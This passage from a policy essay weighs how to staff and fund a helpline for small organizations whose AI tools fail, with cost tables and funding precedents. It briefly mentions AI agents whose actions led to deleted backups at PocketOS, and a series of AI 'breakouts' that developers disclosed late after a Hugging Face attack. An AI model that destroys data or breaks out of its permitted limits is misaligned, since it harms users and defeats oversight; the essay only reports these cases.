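Neither side of this debate says much about the clinic. The IT-ISAC piece focuses on attackers who use AI, while the agenda covers protecting AI systems and defending against them. Everything both sides call for could be done without anyone testing the booking assistant. Existing centers are taking on AI work, but much of it involves using AI for cyber defense. In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC to help state and local governments do this. Cybersecurity Dive (2026)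 reported that, at a conference earlier in the year, an executive of the retail and hospitality sector's center said such groups were scrambling to learn how AI could help them analyze and distribute warnings.

### Would safer products make response unnecessary?

A skeptic might object that all four designs respond to AI failures rather than prevent them, and that small organizations would need no emergency service if suppliers sold safer AI.

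This extends "secure by design," a principle that CISA and agencies in several other countries set out for software in 2023. They argued that software companies had left too much of the security work to customers, who had to install fixes, change default passwords and pay extra for basic protections. The smallest customers often did none of this. The agencies wanted manufacturers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products with the safe settings already on. Later that year, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, CISA and many partner agencies applied the principle to AI in a set of guidelines. They reasoned that users often can't see or understand the risks in an AI system, so its suppliers should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain.

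There is a good economic case for having the supplier do this work. Suppose a doctor needs ten hours to write and check fixed instructions for every procedure a booking assistant might mention. The supplier can pay for those ten hours once and spread the cost over 300 clinics. If each clinic did the work itself, the total would be 3,000 hours, and many clinics would never start. The supplier would pay first and probably recover some of the money through higher prices. At present, clinics and their patients bear much of the cost, often by paying for the consequences of an accident.

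A design change by the hosting company could also have saved PocketOS's backups. Keeping deleted backups for a week would have given every customer that protection, whatever their agents did.

The US government has adopted a narrower version of the idea. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 2025 Action Plan stressed removing vulnerabilities from AI software the government buys. A clinic benefits only if the supplier sells the same safer version to everyone.

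Still, safer products would not end the need for incident response, because some failures come from how an organization uses a sound product. A town office could give a good chatbot last year's fee schedule, and the chatbot would quote the old fees to every resident who asked. The developer might never notice, because the chatbot was working as intended. A charity could also buy a tool for drafting letters and let a volunteer use it to advise people about evictions.

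Growth in use can also cancel out a drop in the error rate. In the earlier example, about five patients a week got the wrong fasting advice at an error rate of 1 in 200. If the developer cuts the rate to 1 in 2,000 and the better product attracts ten times as many patients, about five a week will still get the wrong advice. Each error will also be harder to confirm, because an investigator will need about 6,000 trials, instead of 600, for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

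Suppliers also have reasons to play failures down. Admitting a fault can cost them sales and invite lawsuits, and they usually hold the evidence. Constantin reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and other AI companies disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The delays may not have been deliberate, since a developer can itself be slow to discover such an event, as Anthropic was in Philadelphia. But the person harmed can't tell whether a supplier isn't looking or is hiding something.

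In 2001, the computer scientist Ross Anderson described how the burden of proof affects product quality. When a customer disputed a withdrawal from a cash machine, US banks had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless, while US banks suffered much less fraud and spent less on security. By this reasoning, an independent service that can establish what happened would also give suppliers a reason to build safer products. Without one, suppliers can dismiss many complaints and learn nothing from them.

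Liability law pushes in the same direction. The European Union's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. That might eventually help a patient in the father's position, but the patient would first have to suspect the software, and a lawsuit takes too long to warn the patients due tomorrow.

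The 2023 guidelines on secure AI advise developers to plan for incidents because some are inevitable. Secure design and incident response serve different purposes, but a supplier can make both easier by keeping logs and an earlier version of its system ready.

### Japan's choice

Japan has mostly extended institutions it already had. It opened its AI Safety Institute in 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which has received reports of software vulnerabilities since 2004. IPA checks the reports, and the national response team, JPCERT/CC, contacts the suppliers. IPA also runs a computer security advice line for the public. It sets the requirements for a low-cost package of monitoring, emergency help and simple insurance that private companies sell to small firms.

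Japan has an advantage in reaching small businesses because the people who write its guidance on AI incidents work in the same agency as people who already deal with those businesses. In the United States, those jobs are spread across NIST, CISA, Carnegie Mellon and the sector centers.

Japan's arrangement is weaker on access. Its 2025 law promoting AI requires the government to study cases in which the improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and to give businesses guidance based on the findings. These cases can include harms with no attacker, but the law carries no fines, so investigators depend on companies' cooperation. The AI institute does research and writes guidance but is not an emergency service, so a clinic in Osaka with a faulty AI assistant would still have to begin with its supplier. Japan shows that a country can house AI work beside small-business support,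 but nobody has yet measured whether small firms there recover any better.

### Dividing the work

None of the four designs is good enough alone, but they have different weaknesses, so the work can be divided. Suppliers should be responsible for acting first, because only they can restore an earlier version or reach every customer within hours. They should also have to send a copy of each serious report to an outside team, which can question their account and take calls from people who are not customers.

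That outside team should be an existing team given a wider remit, at least at first. It already has contacts and procedures, but it would need outside specialists to call and the power to demand records. Sector centers could pass on its warnings, and AI developers could exchange details about their agents through their own channel within a center such as IT-ISAC.

In the United States, CERT/CC may be a better host than CISA. It already receives reports about AI, works beside Carnegie Mellon's AI response team and has no power to punish anyone. But the AI team has focused on defense and national security, and CERT/CC might not want thousands of calls about chatbots. If so, a consumer or health agency could take those calls and pass the technical cases to CERT/CC.

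A new national body would be worth the delays if, after two years, the wider team was still closing cases because it found no attacker, and its managers regarded an AI system's wrong answers as somebody else's job. More money for the same team would not fix that. If developers were still refusing to hand over logs, stronger legal powers would be needed, which Congress could give to the existing team or to a new one.

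## Who would staff the service, and who would pay for it?

Whichever team takes on AI failures will need more people and a way to pay them every year. Published team sizes allow a rough estimate of the staff and money needed.

### The people it needs

Mark Zajicek had no background in security when he answered CERT's telephone, but by 2004 he was teaching others to set up response teams. *Creating and Managing Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (Zajicek, 2004) lists hotline staff, incident handlers and several kinds of technical analyst among a team's core members. It puts lawyers, press officers and technical writers in a second group, whom a team can often borrow from its parent organization.

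An AI incident response service would need call handlers first. Zajicek warns that triage can be a single point of failure because every report passes through it. If a handler files a report of the fasting advice as an ordinary customer complaint, no analyst will see it. He also notes that standard written replies save time, and that new staff at CERT/CC attended a confidentiality briefing before dealing with callers. A patient person with a good script could learn the job in weeks.

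Technical analysts are harder to find. They would design the repeated tests, read the developer's logs and judge whether a correction had worked. In 2004 there were already too few experienced incident handlers to fill the open jobs, whether a team hired its own, used contractors or outsourced the work. People who understand both incidents and AI models are probably even scarcer, and AI developers can pay them more than a public helpline can.

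Zajicek treats contacting suppliers as one of an incident handler's many tasks. An AI service should make it somebody's main job, because the developer holds most of the evidence. The UK's Revenge Porn Helpline, which asks websites to take down intimate images, shows what regular dealings with companies can achieve. SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025* says the helpline reported more than 20,800 images that year and got over 94% of them removed. An AI developer may have to investigate before it knows what to change, though, whereas a website can delete an image in seconds.

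The service could keep lawyers and clinicians on call instead of employing them. In Pakistan, the Digital Rights Foundation's legal team helped with about one case for every 21 complaints its helpline received in 2025. ENISA's 2006 *A step-by-step approach on how to set up a CSIRT* recommends including a legal specialist from the start and suggests adding a communication expert who can translate between technicians and the people they serve.

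The smallest workable team is larger than a town or a trade association might expect. ENISA's *Recruitment of CSIRT staff handbook* calls three incident handlers the absolute minimum. The 2006 guide gives these figures, which allow for sickness and holidays:

| Service | Minimum full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Warnings and incident handling | 4 |
| Full service in office hours | 6 to 8 |
| Full service day and night | About 12 |

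Night cover is expensive because a week contains 21 eight-hour shifts and one person works five of them. Keeping one person on duty at all times therefore takes at least 4.2 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. ENISA's *How to Setup Up CSIRT and SOC* (2020) says continuous cover requires six teams, and suggests cheaper arrangements such as one person on duty with a phone or an outside company that takes the first call. An AI service could ask an existing medical advice line to answer at night and wake an analyst only if patients were in danger.

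All these numbers are rules of thumb. Zajicek says that no scientific study of team size existed, only anecdotes, and that a team must start from its own workload when deciding how many people it needs.

### CISA's staff

CISA, the US agency with the most relevant experience, has been shrinking. It had about 3,400 employees at the end of the Biden administration. By mid-2025 nearly 1,000 had left or been removed from active service, according to Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). In January 2026 Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting head, told Congress that "we have the staff that we need," Cybersecurity Dive reported. His successor, Nick Andersen, announced plans in March to hire more than 300 people.

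In June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that CISA had about 2,200 staff and should have 2,800 (CyberScoop's *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels*, 2026). But the administration's fiscal 2027 budget proposal would eliminate nearly 900 more positions (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *As America's Infrastructure Faces Cyber Threats*). The White House budget director told a congressman who asked about the hiring plan that Mullin had not formally requested more full-time employees.

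*CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 250 CISA recruits were waiting for security clearances in September. Andersen wants infrastructure experts with broad knowledge who can "pivot from day to day," according to *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026). Flexible staff would suit a service that helps organizations as different as clinics and charities, but Andersen's stated priorities do not include one.

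Under the larger hiring plan, DHS expected to add about 600 people to CISA over 12 months or more once the Senate had confirmed a new director (HSToday, *DHS Plans to Rebuild CISA Workforce After Director Confirmation*). President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's security chief, in November, when the agency had been without a permanent director for nearly 22 months (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA*). Even if the Senate confirmed him in January 2027, CISA would not reach 2,800 staff until about January 2028. A university or charity could probably hire faster, since most people answering calls about chatbots would not need a security clearance.

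### How many people?

Suppose a country has one million small deployers and 1% of them call in a year. That makes 10,000 cases. Most callers need an hour of advice, some need a day's work, and a few have a serious failure that takes weeks to investigate:

| Share of cases | Cases | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 18% | 1,800 | 8 | 14,400 |
| 2% | 200 | 60 | 12,000 |
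| All | 10,000 | 3.4 on average | 34,400 |

A full-time employee is paid for roughly 2,000 hours a year, and a reasonable guess is that 1,200 of them are left for cases after holidays, training, meetings and quiet shifts. At that rate, 34,400 hours of casework would require about 29 people. The 200 hardest cases would take up more than a third of their casework time.

These inputs are invented, and changing them matters a great deal:

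| Change to the example | Hours a year | Case staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34,400 | 29 |
| 0.25% of deployers call | 8,600 | 7 |
| 5% of deployers call | 172,000 | 143 |
| 5% of cases take 60 hours, and 77% take one | 52,100 | 43 |
| Better checklists cut the eight-hour cases to two hours | 23,600 | 20 |

Judging by real helplines, the call rate could be well below 1%. Scotland has roughly 100,000 businesses with employees, and its incident helpline received 263 calls in a year. Even if every call came from a business, the rate would be about a quarter of 1%. The Manila Times (2021) reported that Access Now's worldwide helpline took about seven years to reach its first 10,000 cases.

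The assumption that 2% of cases are hard is easier to defend. Australia's hotline answered over 42,500 calls in 2024–25, and the agency behind it responded to 1,253 incidents that year, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). That is about three incidents per hundred calls, although some incidents probably reached the agency by other routes. The one-hour estimate for the other cases may be too optimistic, because Digital Rights Foundation's *Rise in cases involving minors flags urgent child online safety crisis* (2026) counts 776 follow-ups that year, about one for every four new complaints.

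The example also leaves out users and affected outsiders. The Revenge Porn Helpline recorded nearly 25,000 reports in 2025 about just one kind of harm. A service open to everyone who had received bad advice from a chatbot could get far more reports from the public than from the million deployers. It would be sensible to run a pilot in one region and count the calls before hiring 29 people.

### A week with 10,000 calls

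The worst problem is a sudden surge in demand, which annual averages don't show. Suppose a supplier of booking assistants releases a faulty update, and 10,000 customers each need an hour of help in the same week. The 29 staff have about 670 case hours a week, so even if they dropped all other work, they would need about fifteen weeks to help everyone. By then, most of the patients' appointments would have long passed.

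Hiring enough people for such a week would be wasteful. Even if each person could spend 35 hours on the phone, the service would need 286 people, and about 257 of them would have little to do for the rest of the year. Borrowing staff from other teams would help, but twice the usual staff would still have more than seven times as much work as they could do.

But these 10,000 callers all have the same problem, so one analyst can work out what is wrong and one doctor can approve the instructions for patients. The supplier can then display the warning to every customer. If that answers 95% of the callers' questions, 500 calls remain. The usual staff could handle those within the week by postponing some other cases. Restoring the earlier version would also stop new patients from getting the wrong advice, which adding telephone staff would not do.

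Warnings can also help find victims who would not have called. Martin (2026), in *Australia’s spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets*, reports that Australia's cyber agency alerted 340 organizations in May to flaws in web hosting software. The alert helped uncover more than 60 confirmed incidents, or more than one for every six recipients. Nobody knows how many of the victims would have noticed without the alert, but the agency would have taken far longer to find them by waiting for them to call.

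The service should therefore keep some staff writing warnings and pressing the supplier to act, even while calls go unanswered. Callers can hear recorded instructions on how to switch off the assistant and which patients to phone first.

### Could AI answer the calls?

An AI system could answer 10,000 people at once, at any hour and in many languages. Whether it should do so depends on the task, and there is better evidence for using AI to help trained staff than for using it to replace them.

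In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI tool. The tool raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Novices gained the most, while the most experienced agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly. This is promising for a helpline with newly trained call handlers, though the study covered routine support for business software.

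A randomized trial tested security triage with a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. James Bono of Microsoft reported in 2025 that analysts who used it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as those without it. They did not simply accept the product's judgment when it labeled an email malicious. Microsoft sells the product, so an independent trial would be more convincing. A phishing email is also easier to check than a complaint about medical advice.

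The results are worse when the person using the AI is not an expert. In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or their usual source. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the models identified one in fewer than 35%, and did no better than the comparison group. These users often left out important facts or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

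Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Still, an office manager calling about a failed assistant is in a similar position because she doesn't know which details matter. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients did not predict how real people fared. A helpline should therefore test an AI call handler with real office managers before relying on it.

Another risk is that a helper running on the same model as the failed product might repeat its mistake. If the manager asked whether a light breakfast is safe before sedation, she might get the same wrong answer and take it as confirmation. Choosing a different developer's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the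 same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so with three wrong answers, chance would produce a match only a third of the time. A widespread fault in a popular model could also disable the helper when it was most needed.

AI would only modestly reduce the number of staff needed. If it made staff 15% more productive on the 8,000 one-hour calls, it would save about 1,000 hours a year, less than one full-time job. Even if AI handled all those calls alone, the remaining 26,400 hours of harder work would require 22 people. Its best uses are probably grouping similar complaints, drafting notes for a person to check and, during a surge, repeating instructions that an expert has approved. A person should decide whether anyone is in danger and whether to close a case.

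### What it would cost

The following budget uses the original 29 people and assumes US wages. The unit costs are guesses:

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Case staff | 29 at $130,000, including benefits and office costs | $3.77 million |
| Night and weekend cover | 6 at $130,000 | $0.78 million |
| Managers, trainers, warning writers | 6 at $150,000 | $0.90 million |
| Lawyers and clinicians on call | 2,000 hours at $250 | $0.50 million |
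| Telephones, secure records, testing | | $0.80 million |
| Total | | $6.75 million |

That comes to $6.75 per small deployer, $675 per case, or about $196 per hour of case work. At a call rate of 5%, case staff alone would cost $18.6 million. Neither figure is large for a national government, so the harder problem is finding a funder that will reliably pay every year without controlling what the service says.

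### Taxes, fees and donations

Taxes can pay for a service that anyone may use. America's poison centers are a good precedent. A parent calls a free national number and reads out the name on a bottle. A nurse or pharmacist looks up the ingredients, with a toxicologist on call for hard cases. The centers advise on about two million human exposures a year. The federal government contributes roughly $27 million, and states, hospitals and others pay most of the rest. A 2012 study by the Lewin Group, a consulting firm, estimated that the centers saved about $13 for every dollar spent, but the firm did the study for the centers' own association.

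However, public funding depends on politics. Congress cut the centers' federal funding by about a quarter in 2011. CISA depends much more heavily on a single budget, and only 40% of its staff worked for much of the 2026 shutdown, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mullin warns of challenges with DHS restart after thousands quit during shutdown*. A government that wants to promote its AI industry might also discourage a service it funds from criticizing a large developer.

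A service funded by membership fees answers to the people who use it. Zajicek gives AusCERT as an example of a team funded by subscriptions, while teams in Canada and Malaysia charged for each service. But many small deployers would not join, and those that expect trouble would be the most likely to. Suppose 100,000 of the million joined and made 3,000 of the 10,000 calls. The service would need nine case staff, but its night cover, management and equipment would cost as much as before. The total would be about $3.8 million, or $38 per member instead of $6.75.

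Even $38 is far below the $1,495 that MS-ISAC, the towns' sharing center, now charges its smallest members, though it provides much more than a helpline. Most of its members left after it began charging, and the government had also banned towns from using federal grants to pay the fee, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). Charging fees also excludes affected outsiders, who can't know in advance that they should join.

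Donors can start a service quickly and fund help for people who will never be customers, but they may withdraw. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the Internet and sends free warnings to network owners and national response teams, relied on the equipment company Cisco for most of its money. Cisco withdrew in 2020, and Shadowserver suddenly needed $400,000 to move its computers and another $1.7 million to get through the year. It survived because other donors stepped in. Technology companies are also among the most likely donors to an AI helpline, and its staff might hesitate to publish a warning about a company that pays them.

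### A levy on developers

A levy makes the companies that sell AI pay for some of the damage AI does. If the companies covered had combined sales of $50 billion, a levy of $1.35 per $10,000 of sales would raise $6.75 million.

British gambling companies show why such payments should be compulsory. For years their licenses required them to contribute to research, prevention and treatment but set no minimum, and each company chose which approved organizations to support. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep from bets after paying winnings, which the government expected to raise about £100 million a year. The government decides how to divide the money, so a company can no longer punish a critical charity by cutting its donation. The change hurt some existing services, and GambleAware, the charity that had distributed much of the voluntary money, announced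 that it would close.

America's Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund comes closer to emergency response. Oil companies have paid into it through a tax that rose to 9 cents a barrel. When oil reaches a beach, the Coast Guard can use the fund to start the cleanup immediately, even if the source is unknown. People with losses can claim from the fund if the spiller is unknown or refuses to pay, and the government then tries to recover the money from the spiller. A similar fund for AI could help a charity flooded with fake requests for help before anyone had traced them to a developer. But the oil tax needs periodic renewal, and Congress let it lapse for all of 2019.

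A levy on only the largest model developers would collect nothing from smaller firms that cause failures themselves, such as one that badly connects a sound model to a clinic's calendar. Extending the levy to every seller of AI software would mean collecting small sums from thousands of firms, which could cost more than it raises. Charging only the large developers is simpler, and they can pass some of the cost on to product developers through their prices.

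### Insurers

Insurers already provide much of the emergency help that small firms get after a computer break-in. Many cyber policies include a hotline. The insurer assigns a lawyer, who usually brings in investigators from an approved list, and the policy pays their fees above an agreed amount. The firm doesn't have to find an expert or negotiate a price. In the UK government's 2025 survey, 62% of businesses with 10 to 49 workers said they had some insurance against cyber risks, often as part of a wider policy.

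The arrangement is less good at spreading lessons. *Lessons Lost* (2023), by Daniel Woods, Rainer Böhme, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Schwarcz, draws on 69 interviews with people in the business. It found that lawyers directing an investigation often told technicians not to write formal reports, and restricted access to any documents the technicians did produce, because a report could be used against the client in court. These practices protect the insured firm but would leave the other 299 clinics uninformed.

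Help is also usually triggered by a security failure. Coalition, a cyber insurer unrelated to the Coalition for Secure AI, confirmed in 2024 that its policies could cover security failures caused by AI. A clinic whose assistant recommends breakfast has had no security failure, so the hotline might not be able to help.

General liability insurance, which covers injuries to customers, is becoming less certain to cover harm from generative AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A shop with that exclusion could be uninsured if its chatbot told a customer to mix two dangerous cleaning products. The clinic would look first to its malpractice policy, which has its own terms.

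In 2025 the startup Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The *Financial Times* gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy might cover a bad update, but it would be less useful for an assistant that had always been wrong once in every 200 answers. If one of those wrong answers injured somebody, the assistant's performance would not have declined.

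Insurers have run a public emergency service before. From 1833 London's fire insurers jointly paid for a fire brigade, which also fought fires in uninsured buildings because those fires could spread to insured ones. After a fire in Tooley Street in 1861 cost them about £2 million, they told the government they would no longer fund the brigade. Parliament created a public brigade in 1865 but made insurers contribute £35 a year for every £1 million of property they covered. AI faults also spread between customers, but an insurer saves money only when it protects its own policyholders, so it has little reason to warn everyone else.

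### Dividing the bill

| Payer | Precedent | Who is left out | What the payer can influence | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Poison centers, about $27 million in federal money | Nobody in principle | Priorities and criticism of favored industries | Budget cuts and shutdowns |
| Members | MS-ISAC, from $1,495 a year | Non-members and outsiders | Which services come first | Most members left |
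| Developers | British gambling levy, about £100 million a year | Depends on the law | Little, if a public body allocates the money | Voluntary payments had no minimum; the US oil tax lapsed |
| Insurers | London fire brigade, £35 per £1 million insured after 1865 | Usually the uninsured | Choice of experts, and what they write down | London's insurers withdrew after a very large loss |
| Donors | Shadowserver, about $2.1 million needed in 2020 | Whoever the donor overlooks | Which problems get attention | The main donor withdrew |

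A compulsory levy is the best source for the regular budget, as long as a public body collects it and developers have no say over cases or warnings. It would pay to help users and outsiders as well as customers. Taxes or donations could fund the pilot, since a levy needs legislation and nobody yet knows how many people would call. Insurers could pay for their policyholders' cases, provided the service may share the technical facts without naming the client.

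The supplier should pay separately for any surge in calls it causes. For 10,000 one-hour calls at $196 an hour, it would pay $1.96 million. If it warned its customers promptly and only 500 of them still had to call, it would pay $98,000. The saving of about $1.86 million would give a large supplier a reason to send the warning itself. The law would need to cap the charge for small suppliers, and the levy would have to cover the charges of any that went bankrupt.
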